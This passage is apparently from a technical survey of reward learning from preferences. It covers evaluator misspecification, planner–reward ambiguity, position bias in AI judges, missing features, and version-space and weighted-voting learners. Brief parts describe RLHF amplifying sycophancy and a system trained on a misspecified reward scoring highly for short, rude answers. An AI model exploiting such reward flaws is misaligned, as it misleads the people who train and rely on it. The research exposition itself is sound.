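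They accept that versions of the model with separate error rates for each person and item could describe much of this inconsistency. But they argue that a missing preference, a preference formed on the spot and a misread question call for different remedies, such as dropping the answer or rewriting the question. They also found that errors didn't cancel out. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the raters scored content 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 19 per cent of prompts.

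## When the evaluator follows a different rule

Occasional slips tend to average out as choices accumulate, but consistent departures from rational response don't. If the evaluator never notices products in dull packaging, or favours whichever answer comes second, more choices either make the learner more confident in the wrong weights or rule out every possible set of weights.

An empty version space is a warning that the evaluator may follow a different rule, but it arises only if the choices contradict every linear reward. If a rational evaluator with some other weights would have made the same choices, the version space converges on those weights and the record contains no warning.

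### Why behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation can separate an agent's preferences from how it acts on them. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains any biases and mistakes the agent has, and a rational planner is one possibility.

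Suppose the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, and call this behaviour π. A pair (p, R) explains the behaviour if p(R) = π. The argument has four steps.

1. Every reward function can explain the behaviour. For any R, there is a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π.
2. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because some absurd ones are among the simplest. One combines the planner that ignores its input with a reward of zero. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward. Both need only a few lines of code beyond a description of π. No explanation can be much simpler than π itself, since running the planner on the reward produces π.
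3. Reversing the reward makes almost no difference to simplicity. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of its input and then does what p would do. If (p, R) explains the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), in which the agent wants the exact opposite and acts against its own wishes.
4. The explanation that people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify, for instance, how far an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect for wine. A description of the behaviour doesn't include this division into preference and bias.

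The first step is a simple proof. The next two are proofs that hold for any programming language that can express these operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that judgements of rationality differ between cultures, between people and within one person. If the conjecture were false, the reversed explanation would still be about as simple as the reasonable one.

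Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever an AI system does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the maximum. As the first step showed, the observed behaviour can't rule out that reward function.

In the running example, an evaluator with weights (0.8, 0.6) who always picks the best answer makes the same choices as one with weights (−0.8, −0.6) who always picks the worst. The learner avoided this ambiguity by assuming that the evaluator chooses rationally and that neither accuracy nor brevity counts against an answer.

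### Three replies

One reply, which Armstrong and Mindermann endorse, is to add assumptions. People infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share beliefs about which preferences are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions. The argument therefore leaves reward inference possible, but it shows that the result depends on an assumption about how the evaluator chooses, which the observed choices can't fully test.

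Observed choices can partly test whether the evaluator is rational if rewards must be linear in a few features. This restriction usually rules out a reward of 1 for whatever the evaluator picks, which would fit any record of choices, so some records fit no rational evaluator. An empty version space means that either the reward isn't linear in those features or the evaluator doesn't respond rationally, but it doesn't show which.

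Another reply is to observe the evaluator on more varied menus. This works when the evaluator chooses optimally and several rewards favour the same choices on the menus seen so far. It doesn't separate (p, R) from (−p, −R), because the two pairs predict the same behaviour on every menu.

A more promising reply is to use evidence other than choices. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation.

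Reading Alice's decision procedure could show which of two rules she follows. Under one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. Under the other, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. This works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance. Developers can inspect an AI judge's computations far more easily than a person's brain, but they still have to establish what the computations represent.

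### Judging decisions instead of totals

When a person compares two stretches of behaviour, learners usually treat the preferred one as having the higher total reward. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall it hasn't hit yet, and another shows a car scraping the wall but avoiding a crash. The first car has the higher total so far, but most people would probably prefer the second clip.

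Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this the clip's regret, but it is a property of the behaviour on screen and not the learner's regret R_T, so "shortfall" is a clearer name here. If actions have predictable results,

shortfall = V(start) − (total reward in the clip + V(end)),

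where V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a given situation. The speeding car has a large shortfall because V(end) is terrible. Their model is the same as Bradley–Terry, with the advantage in shortfall in place of the lead in reward.

They tested both models on a delivery game in which a van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination adds 50 to the reward, and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. Each move subtracts 1 or 2 depending on the road, coins add 1, and roadblocks subtract 1. Online participants learned these rewards, played practice rounds, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

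| Model of the choices | Average loss (lower is better) | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Total reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Shortfall | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts the loss into a geometric mean. The shortfall model fits better, but neither predicts individual choices well. When the difference in total reward was held constant, participants also tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position.

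The rewards learned with the shortfall model also led to near-optimal driving more often when there were up to about 90 preferences. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. However, the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help the total-reward model. Without that batch, the total-reward model led to worse driving than random moves.

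A version-space learner can go wrong if it assumes that the evaluator judges clips by their totals. Suppose it counts scrapes and crashes in each clip, and the evaluator prefers a clip of a car that scraped the wall to one of a car about to crash. No crash has happened yet, so the counts differ only by one scrape, and the learner concludes that the weight on scrapes can't be negative. If the evaluator also prefers a clean pass to a scrape, the weight can't be positive either. Only zero remains, which makes the version space completely flat. The learner can detect the problem by checking for this flatness, but otherwise it gets no warning.

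Knox and colleagues also prove that if an evaluator judges by shortfall and compares every possible pair of clips infinitely often, the choices determine which policies are optimal. A clip has zero shortfall exactly when every action in it is optimal, so the top-ranked clips show the optimal actions in every situation. Any reward that reproduces the ranking must therefore have the same optimal actions. The theorem covers only the environment in which the evaluator made the comparisons, so the reward may still fail in a new one.

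An evaluator who judges by totals can leave the optimal policy unknown in several ways.

- **Gambles.** A gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, and the safe option pays 0. An evaluator who never errs prefers seeing a win to seeing the safe option, and the safe option to a loss. The ranking would be the same if the prize were 9, although the gamble would then be a bad idea.
- **Tasks that can end early.** Adding 2 to the reward for every step never changes a choice between clips of equal length. But a van that loses 1 per step hurries to its destination, while a van that gains 1 per step would rather never arrive.
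- **Clips of a single step.** Choices between them don't reveal how much less the evaluator values later rewards. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known uses of human preferences in language-model training have this form.

### Options the evaluator never considered

The learner may also be wrong about which options the evaluator was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger bag in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

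Observing more shopping trips won't necessarily correct a wrong assumption about how the shopper chooses. A shopper who looks at dull packages only when there are no flashy ones chooses exactly like someone with a very large weight on flashiness. If packaging is one of the features, the version space converges on that large weight and never becomes empty. This is an example of the ambiguity between planner and reward, because limited attention and a taste for flashy packaging explain the same choices.

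In other cases the problem does show up in the record. Suppose the evaluator in the running example sees the menu (0.6, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.4) but overlooks the last answer and picks (0.6, 0.2). The learner treats (0.5, 0.4) as rejected and keeps only the angles from 0 to 26.6 degrees, which excludes the true angle of 36.9 degrees. As before, a later choice of (0.2, 0.6) over (0.5, 0.1) would rule out all the remaining angles.

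The learner gets an immediate warning if the evaluator picks something the learner thought was unavailable. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot then fall back on a safe default. To study cases without such a warning, they simulated people demonstrating routes across four grids containing lava. The robot inferred the reward under a noisy-choice model but assumed the wrong set of possible routes. Each row of the table gives the extra loss, averaged over 24 cases, compared with a robot that knew the right set.

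| Routes the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best route in either set? | Average extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| Some real options missing | yes | 0.04 |
| Some extra options added | yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some added | yes | 0.00 |
| Some extra options added | no | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some added | no | 2.06 |

The first two averages cancel because swapping the robot's and the person's sets turns one case into the other and reverses the result. In the last row, the person's choice can be the worst route on the robot's list. The robot then infers the opposite of the truth, and in one case the extra loss was 24.7. A version-space learner would make the same mistake, since every cut from such a choice excludes w* and keeps −w*.

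Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set, which makes the last row less likely. If the evaluator picks the best option among those considered, it is safer for a version-space learner to count an option as rejected only when it is sure that the evaluator considered it. Leaving out doubtful options loses some cuts but never produces a false one.

### Evaluators who are still learning

An evaluator may not yet know which options are best. For example, a bandit algorithm repeatedly picks from the same menu, observes a noisy reward each time and gradually settles on the best option. A learner that observes only the algorithm's picks and assumes rational response soon runs into contradictions. If the algorithm picks x in one round and x′ in another, the true weights would have to score the two equally. Once the algorithm has tried enough different options, only the zero vector satisfies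 all these constraints, and the version space, which excludes that vector, is empty.

Learning may be harder to detect from an evaluator's choices. Someone new to a city may choose routes based on false beliefs about traffic and never face the same options again. The method then keeps the incorrect constraints it inferred from those choices, and later choices may or may not contradict them.

If the learner knows how the evaluator learns, early picks become useful evidence. Guha, James and colleagues (2024), in *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits*, infer linear weights from a single run of phased elimination. In each phase, this algorithm tries the remaining options, estimates their rewards and drops those that seem worse than the best by more than a threshold. The threshold halves each phase, so the phase in which the algorithm drops an option shows roughly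 how much worse that option is than the best.

The learner selects d options that the algorithm dropped in the last phase and that point in well-spread directions. It assigns each of them the best option's reward minus a small margin, then solves for the weights by least squares. After T rounds, the relative error is of order

T^(−(ω−1)/(2ω)),

where ω is at least 1 and describes how smoothly the set of options curves around the best one. When ω is 2, halving the error takes a run 16 times as long. When ω is very large it takes a run about four times as long, which is close to the best possible, since no method can achieve an error below order √(d/T).

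A rational evaluator choosing from a fixed menu would reveal only the normal cone of its favourite option, however many times it chose. But Guha and colleagues assume that the learner knows the evaluator's algorithm, the options remaining in each phase, and the best option and its reward. They acknowledge that other bandit algorithms are more popular in practice, and people are unlikely to follow this one.

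### Choices that depend on the rest of the menu

Under rational response, adding an inferior option never changes which of the others is better. People violate this in well-known ways. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes the attraction effect, in which an option becomes more popular when a decoy is added that is clearly worse than it but not clearly worse than the other option. In the related compromise effect, an added option makes one of the original two more popular by making it look like a middle choice between extremes.

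In the running example, the evaluator prefers (0.3, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.2). Suppose someone adds the decoy (0.4, 0.1), which is worse than (0.5, 0.2) on both features but more accurate than (0.3, 0.6). An evaluator who judges answers by their rank on each feature could now switch to (0.5, 0.2), because its lead over (0.3, 0.6) on accuracy grows from one place to two, while it remains one place behind on brevity. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows that changes in rank can produce the attraction effect even if the evaluator considers the same features throughout.

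If the decoy is always present, the learner keeps only angles up to 26.6 degrees, with no sign of a problem. If the data also include the choice made without the decoy, the only angle that fits is 26.6 degrees, where the two answers tie. Showing the same pair alongside different alternatives is therefore an easy way to test for this effect.

AI systems are also sensitive to context. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested 12 language models on choices between products. Contextual cues substantially affected choice rates in every model, and neither larger model size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced these effects. But only a quarter of the model-cue combinations showed the predicted change in sensitivity to the products' features. Weights inferred from an AI judge in one context may therefore not predict its choices in another.

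An evaluator's preferences can also form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains cycles as the result of different attributes dominating different comparisons. The differences A − B, B − C and C − A add up to zero, so weights can be consistent with all three preferences only if they score the options equally. A version-space learner can detect that only such weights remain, whereas a Bradley–Terry model always returns a best fit.

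The best-fitting reward can be misleading. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs preferences over four answers in two groups. The average log-odds, weighted by how often each pair comes up, favour the first group, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward gives the second group the higher average. The preferences contain a cycle, with evaluators preferring b to d 98 per cent of the time, d to c 94 per cent and c to b 64 per cent. A version space based on the majority choices would contain only rewards that score b, c and d equally.

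### The order of the options

As Jha's swap tests showed, an AI judge's verdict can depend on which answer it reads first. *BayesJudge* (2026) breaks down the order-dependent verdicts of three models on SummEval, a dataset of text summaries.

| Judge | Order-dependent verdicts | Picked the first summary both times | Picked the second both times | Other inconsistencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
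| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

All three models favoured the second position, but to very different degrees. They are small, so the figures may not carry over to the strongest judges. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality. This is a problem for learners that deliberately query near-ties.

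If the learner shows every pair in both orders, a judge who always picks the second answer seems indifferent between the answers in every pair, and the version space collapses. If it shows each pair once in random order, contradictions appear more gradually. Presentation order is dangerous when it correlates with a feature. For example, if the longer answer always comes second, the learner will infer a preference for length and may never see a contradiction.

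A simple remedy is to treat position as another feature. Let b be the bonus that the judge gives to the second answer. When the second answer wins in both orders, the two tests are

w·(x′ − x) + b ≥ 0 and w·(x − x′) + b ≥ 0,

which means that the reward gap between x and x′ is at most b. When x wins in both orders, its lead is at least the size of b. The true weights remain in the version space, which is still a convex cone but now has one more dimension. The learner must vary the order to separate b from the other weights.

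*DIAL* (2026) describes the same idea for noisy choices, adding display order as a variable to the Bradley–Terry model. It notes that order sensitivity varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison, so a single b may be too simple. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that the order of the possible scores in a rubric, and of the criteria in a prompt, also biases AI judges. It recommends presenting both in a balanced set of orders.

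### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the general case of a learner that has unlimited data but assumes the wrong rule for how the evaluator's behaviour follows from the reward. They ask when the learner still finds a reward with the same optimal policies, or the same ranking of all policies, as the true one.

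Version-space methods assume that the evaluator behaves optimally. If the evaluator follows any other rule, a learner that makes this assumption will infer the wrong optimal policies for at least one reward.

Assuming noisy Bradley–Terry choices is safer. If the learner assumes the wrong sharpness k, the fitted weights have the wrong length but still point in the same direction. For example, if the true value is 10 and the learner assumes 5, the fitted weights are twice as long. If only the optimal policies matter, the evaluator can follow any rule that gives every action some chance of being chosen and the best actions the highest chance. A version-space learner can gain some of this robustness by showing each menu many times and using only the most frequent choice.

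No standard model tolerates a wrong discount rate, which determines how much less later rewards count, or a wrong model of how actions affect the environment. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee nearly correct policies, although Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that it would lead to them. The paper measures the distance between rewards from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way. Any error in the discount rate, however small, can lead to a distance of about 0.5, at which the two rewards are nearly unrelated.

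The reason is that some changes to a reward have no effect on behaviour. If the discount is γ, adding

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward of every step leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, whatever function Φ is. A learner that assumes γ = 0.99 therefore can't rule out any such addition. If the true discount is 0.98, the addition no longer cancels, and 0.01 × Φ(next state) is left over at every step. Nothing limits the size of Φ, so this remainder can outweigh the true reward.

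Under noisy-choice models, very different rewards can produce almost identical behaviour. For example, two evaluators with opposite preferences both choose almost at random if they hardly care about the outcome. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches similar negative conclusions for a wide class of behavioural models when the assumed discount factor or environment model is wrong.

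These are worst cases over all reward functions. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the rewards, for instance to linear ones, may remove the counterexamples, because the features may be unable to express the harmful additions. A choice between two written answers involves no discounting, but when each option is a whole course of behaviour, the discount affects its feature vector, so a wrong discount leads to wrong cuts in the version space.

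Suppose an evaluator repeatedly chooses between some amount of one feature now and some amount of another ten steps later. The evaluator discounts by 0.8 per step, so the later feature counts for 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent, of its full value. A learner that assumes a discount of 0.9 expects it to count for 35 per cent, so it underestimates the feature's weight by a factor of more than three. These wrong weights fit every choice if the delay is always ten steps, but if the delays vary, the choices can eventually rule out all weights under the assumed discount and empty the version space.

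## When the features cannot express the reward

If the reward depends on something the features leave out, even an evaluator who always chooses rationally can mislead the learner. The most dangerous case is a missing feature that is correlated with a listed one.

### A missing feature with a stand-in

Suppose the evaluator in the running example cares about politeness instead of brevity. The true weights are 0.8 on accuracy, 0 on brevity and 0.6 on politeness, but the learner sees only accuracy and brevity. On the observed menus, every answer happens to have equal politeness and brevity scores. The evaluator therefore makes the same two choices as before, and the learner keeps the angles from 26.6 to 45 degrees.

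The next menu contains a short, rude answer and a long, polite one.

| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Politeness (unseen) | Learner's score at 35.8° | Evaluator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and rude | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Long and polite | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.76 |

The learner recommends the short answer and loses 0.30. Its guarantee limits the loss here to 0.08, since its uncertainty angle is 9.2 degrees and the two answers are only 0.5 apart in the features it uses. Keeping the whole version space doesn't help, because every surviving weighting ranks the short answer higher. The learner would therefore treat the ranking as settled by the record and have no reason to ask.

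If politeness were on the list of features, the version space would contain every way of dividing the weight between brevity and politeness, including some that rank the long answer first. The learner can measure its uncertainty about a listed feature, even one that never varies on its own, but not about a feature missing from the list.

The damage is limited while learning continues. When the evaluator picks the long answer, the weight on brevity would have to be zero or negative to explain the choice. No remaining weighting allows that, so the version space becomes empty and the developer can see that something is wrong. A developer who has stopped collecting choices and uses the weights as a fixed reward model gets no such warning, and a system trained on those weights will write short, rude answers and receive high scores.

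Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this failure systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They found that irrelevant features, errors in the stated preferences and unobserved parts of the situation could all make it worse. Optimising a wrong reward drove the system away from the situations in the training data and into ones where the learned reward was high but the true reward was low.

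Length is the best-known stand-in for quality in chatbot reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that the answers people choose tend to be longer than the ones they reject, so a reward model can learn to treat length as quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) varied features such as length and structure one at a time and found that models preferred the more verbose answer 60 per cent of the time and the more structured one 90 per cent of the time. Across all the features tested, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39 per cent of evaluations. Correcting for length can go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that an older reward model favours verbose answers, but state-of-the-art ones can penalise them even when they are correct.

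### Choices that no weights fit

Now suppose the evaluator does care about brevity but finds very short answers curt. Offered (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.9), the evaluator picks the first, although the second is more accurate and shorter. No nonnegative weights except zero fit this choice, so the version space is empty after one round.

Here the learner measures the right quantities, but a linear function of them cannot express the reward. Adding the square of brevity as a third feature fixes this. With weights of 0.8 on accuracy, 1 on brevity and −1 on its square, the first answer scores 0.65 and the second 0.57. The reward is still linear in the three features, so every method described so far applies, as long as the learner allows negative weights.

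Some rewards have sharp thresholds, such as a large penalty for flying below a safe altitude. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, fitted trees of if-then rules to comparisons of simulated flights. These trees were competitive with neural networks and remained readable. A program made the comparisons using a reward based only on features on the learner's list, so the experiments don't show what happens when the list lacks a feature the reward uses.

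### Noticing that something is missing

An empty version space is a crude warning, since a single slip by the evaluator can also cause it. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, proposed a graded one. Their robot assumes that a person with reward weights θ gives an input with probability proportional to

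e^(β × reward of the input under θ).

The number β works like the sharpness k in the Bradley–Terry model. Most methods fix it in advance, but this robot infers β and θ together. If some θ explains the input well, the robot infers a high β. If none does, it infers a low β and gives the input less influence. For example, a person might push a robot arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot has no feature for height above the table. None of its candidate rewards explains the push, so it infers a low β.

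A β of zero also describes someone who acts at random, so a low value doesn't show whether a feature is missing or the person is careless. In the politeness example β would be high, because both observed choices fit perfectly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially when its class of rewards is very flexible. Their remedy is to collect more input, and more varied input, until no single reward can explain all of it.

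Several demonstrations of the same task provide a different signal, because people tend to keep a feature consistent across demonstrations when they attend to it. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may hold the cup upright every time but pass the laptop at very different distances. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, compare each feature's variance across demonstrations with its variance in simulations that either optimise or ignore it. High variance in the distance to the laptop could mean that the person doesn't care about it or that they were busy with the cup, so the robot names the feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account.

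A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The learner keeps its estimates for the features the person demonstrated well, resets the neglected ones to complete uncertainty, and sets the weights of apparently irrelevant ones close to zero. Each question comes with a one-sentence explanation of which features to focus on. In simulations with few questions, this starting point gave results up to 31 per cent better than standard active learning. In a user study, both the starting point and the explanations significantly improved the recovered reward.

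Both methods need a list of candidate features, so they can find a neglected feature only if it is on the list. They also use a language model to judge which features are relevant. If the model judged politeness irrelevant to a task, the follow-up method would push the weight on politeness towards zero, and the person's answers would have to overcome that.

### Learning a feature from comparisons

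Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, used comparisons to learn an extra feature as well as the weights. Their task was simulated driving, with four hand-written features for staying in lane, keeping speed, heading straight and avoiding another car. They added a small neural network whose output serves as a fifth feature:

r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄ + w₅ · (network output).

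The network's inputs are the car's position across the road, heading, speed and distance from the other car. Training adjusts the network and the five weights together to maximize the probability of the participant's choices under a noisy-choice model.

Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions, chosen based on their earlier answers. The researchers trained on 70 of the answers and used the other 30 to select the best networks. They then tested the learned rewards on 75 new questions, which were the same for everyone. Adding the fifth feature improved prediction by 2 to 21 per cent for 14 of the 15 participants. It also made the best driving under the learned rewards vary from person to person, when it had looked almost identical for nearly everyone with the hand-written features alone.

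The exception shows that a reward can predict choices well without producing safe driving when optimised. The hand-written features had predicted this participant's choices better than anyone else's. Adding the network did not improve prediction, and this was the only participant for whom optimising the new reward did not produce safe driving.

A learned feature can express only what its inputs contain. One participant's network assigned the same value to being ahead of the other car as to being an equal distance behind it, because it received the distance but not the direction. When the researchers added an input that distinguishes the two, the network assigned a higher value to being in front. In the running example, a network could not learn politeness from accuracy and brevity alone, and would need the answers themselves as input.

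Flexibility also has a drawback, because a network of this size has about 600 adjustable numbers and a great many settings of them fit 70 comparisons. The researchers also generated the questions using only the hand-written features, so the questions were informative mainly about those features.

Asking about the missing feature directly may be more efficient. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and Tomlin, 2020), a person guides a robot from states where the feature is strongly present to states where it is absent. In experiments with a robot arm, this method required less data than learning a reward from the raw situation, and the reward generalised better. For politeness, an evaluator might arrange answers from most to least polite. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the robot method to teaching several features one at a time, then combining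 them into a reward. *SIRL* (2023) instead learns a general set of features that later tasks can share by asking people which behaviours are similar, but sometimes needs hundreds of questions.

Language models create the opposite problem, which is too many features. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) represent each option by 4,096 numbers that a language model computes, so a choice between two options has thousands of possible explanations. To narrow these down, they ask a language model for reasons someone might choose either option, group the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, and find the direction in the 4,096 numbers that best matches each dimension. The learner infers weights only on these directions.

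They tested the method on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on films with 449. In both, the named dimensions predicted new choices significantly better than the same number of random directions. After each choice, some participants saw statements of what the model had inferred about them and could change or remove these statements. Their edits could improve predictions further.

In the politeness example, the edits add evidence other than choices. An evaluator who reads that they like short answers can object, even though every choice so far fits the claim. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) gives developers a similar opportunity by tracing a reward model's score to a few recognisable features. But any short list can again leave out something a person cares about. The named dimensions captured only 14 to 17 per cent of the variation between options for dilemmas, films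 and wines, and 6 per cent for chatbot answers.

### When extra features expose a conflict

More features don't always make the choices easier to fit. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three answers, described by two yes-or-no features as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). When many people's choices are pooled, the first answer beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each two-thirds of the time.

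A learner given only the first feature can't distinguish the first answer from the third, so it has to predict a 50–50 split between them. With both features it can distinguish all three, but the preferences form a cycle, which no reward can reproduce.

Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's avoidable prediction error is the sum of two parts. As the features become richer, the error from treating different answers as identical shrinks, while the error from conflicts that no single reward can fit tends to grow. In experiments on three datasets of real preferences, the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

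Extra features cannot increase the lowest achievable error if data are unlimited and the scoring function is unrestricted, because the function need not depend on them. In practice, the danger is that a developer will respond to every contradiction by adding features. If the evaluator's preferences are cyclic, or the choices come from people who disagree, no feature of the answers will remove the conflict.

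### Voting over a list of rewards

Version-space methods don't need linear rewards or a short list of features. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts with any finite list of candidate rewards, each of which can depend on the full text of a question and an answer. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In each round, the learner answers a question, then sees one correct answer from the evaluator. A question can have millions of correct answers, so seeing one doesn't tell the learner whether its own, different answer was also correct.

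The usual way to train a language model on such examples is to maximise likelihood, or make the observed answers as probable as possible. Joshi and colleagues show that this can fail with only two candidates. Suppose every question has two possible answers, A and B. One candidate accepts only A, and the other accepts both. If the first is true, the evaluator always answers A, which fits both candidates. On a question it hasn't seen, a learner that maximises likelihood may follow either candidate, so it may answer B. If nearly all questions are new, it can be wrong almost every time, and more data won't help.

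Assuming that the evaluator picks at random among all correct answers may not fix the problem. Under this assumption, a candidate reward that accepts fewer answers gives each one a higher probability. Suppose a question has 20 possible answers. The true reward accepts 11 of them and a false one accepts 10, with only one answer in common, which the evaluator always gives. That answer has a probability of 1/11 under the true reward and 1/10 under the false one, so maximum likelihood selects the false reward. A learner that then picks at random from the 10 answers the false reward accepts is right one time in ten.

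The trouble in both cases is that the learner commits to one candidate. It could instead let all the surviving candidates vote and give the answer that most of them accept. This works eventually, but on a list of n candidates it can make a number of mistakes proportional to n. Joshi and colleagues reduce this to log₂ n by changing the weight of each candidate's vote. After seeing the evaluator's answer, the learner

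- sets a candidate's weight to zero if it rejects the evaluator's answer,
- doubles the weight if the candidate accepts the evaluator's answer but rejects the learner's,
- leaves the weight unchanged if the candidate accepts both.

Suppose four candidates each have a weight of 1, and there are two possible answers. Answer A gets three votes and B gets two, so the learner answers A. The evaluator then gives B.

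| Candidate | Accepts | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | A and B | 1 | 1 |

The learner made a mistake if candidate 3 is true, but not if candidate 4 is. It can't determine which is true, but the update is the same either way.

The proof has two parts. First, the total weight never increases. The learner's answer had at least as many votes as the evaluator's, so the candidates that accept only the learner's answer weigh at least as much as those that accept only the evaluator's. The first group loses all its weight, which offsets the doubling of the second group. Second, the true candidate never loses weight, and its weight doubles with every mistake. After M mistakes it weighs 2^M, which can't exceed the starting total of n, so M ≤ log₂ n. With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes.

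For rewards between 0 and 1 and an evaluator who errs, the learner raises and lowers the weights gradually. Its total loss against the best answers is then at most

(1 + 2γ) Δ_T + (log n)/γ,

where Δ_T is the reward that the evaluator gives up and γ, between 0 and 1, controls the size of the updates. With the best γ, regret against the evaluator's own answers is of order √(Δ_T log n) when the evaluator's errors dominate. The efficient linear method of Sakaue and colleagues has a bound of the same form, with d log T in place of log n.

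The learner outputs a way of answering questions, and Joshi and colleagues stress that the weighted combination of candidates is not an estimate of the true reward. They argue that correct answers alone may not be enough to recover a good reward model, even when they are enough to learn to answer well.

### From a finite list to a continuous class

The bound of log₂ n is infinite for a continuous class such as all linear rewards. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, apply the same technique to generating valid text. To handle infinite lists, they give the candidates unequal starting weights that add up to one. If the true candidate starts with weight p, the learner makes at most log₂(1/p) mistakes. But a continuous class has too many members for each to have a positive weight.

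Dewasurendra (2026), in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*, solved this by voting over approximations at every level of accuracy at once. The method compares rewards by their optimality gaps. For a reward r and a menu X, the gap of an option x is

g_r(X, x) = (highest reward r on the menu) − r(x).

For the true reward, this gap is the learner's loss from recommending x. Two rewards that differ only by a constant on each menu have the same gap function.

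The distance between two rewards is the largest difference between their gaps on any option of any menu. The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of representatives we can choose from the class so that every reward in the class is within ε of at least one of them. In the running example, if options are at most 1 apart, 8 evenly spaced angles cover the range from 0 to 90 degrees with ε = 0.1, and 16 cover it with ε = 0.05. With d weights, halving ε multiplies the number of representatives by about 2^d.

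If the learner votes over a single grid of representatives with accuracy ε, it loses more than 2ε in at most log₂ N(ε) rounds, but it can lose up to 2ε in each remaining round. Even with the best choice of ε, the total loss is of order d log T. To remove the logarithm, Dewasurendra uses a sequence of scales j = 1, 2, 3, ..., each with its own grid of accuracy ε_j = 1/2^(j+1).

Each representative h on the grid for scale j defines a test, which an option passes if its gap under h is at most ε_j. The tolerance matters because the true reward usually lies between grid points. In the second round of the running example, the evaluator's choice has a gap of 0.051 under the weighting at 20 degrees. A rule with no tolerance would discard that weighting. The method keeps its test at scale 3, where the tolerance is 0.063, but discards it at scale 4, where the tolerance is 0.031.

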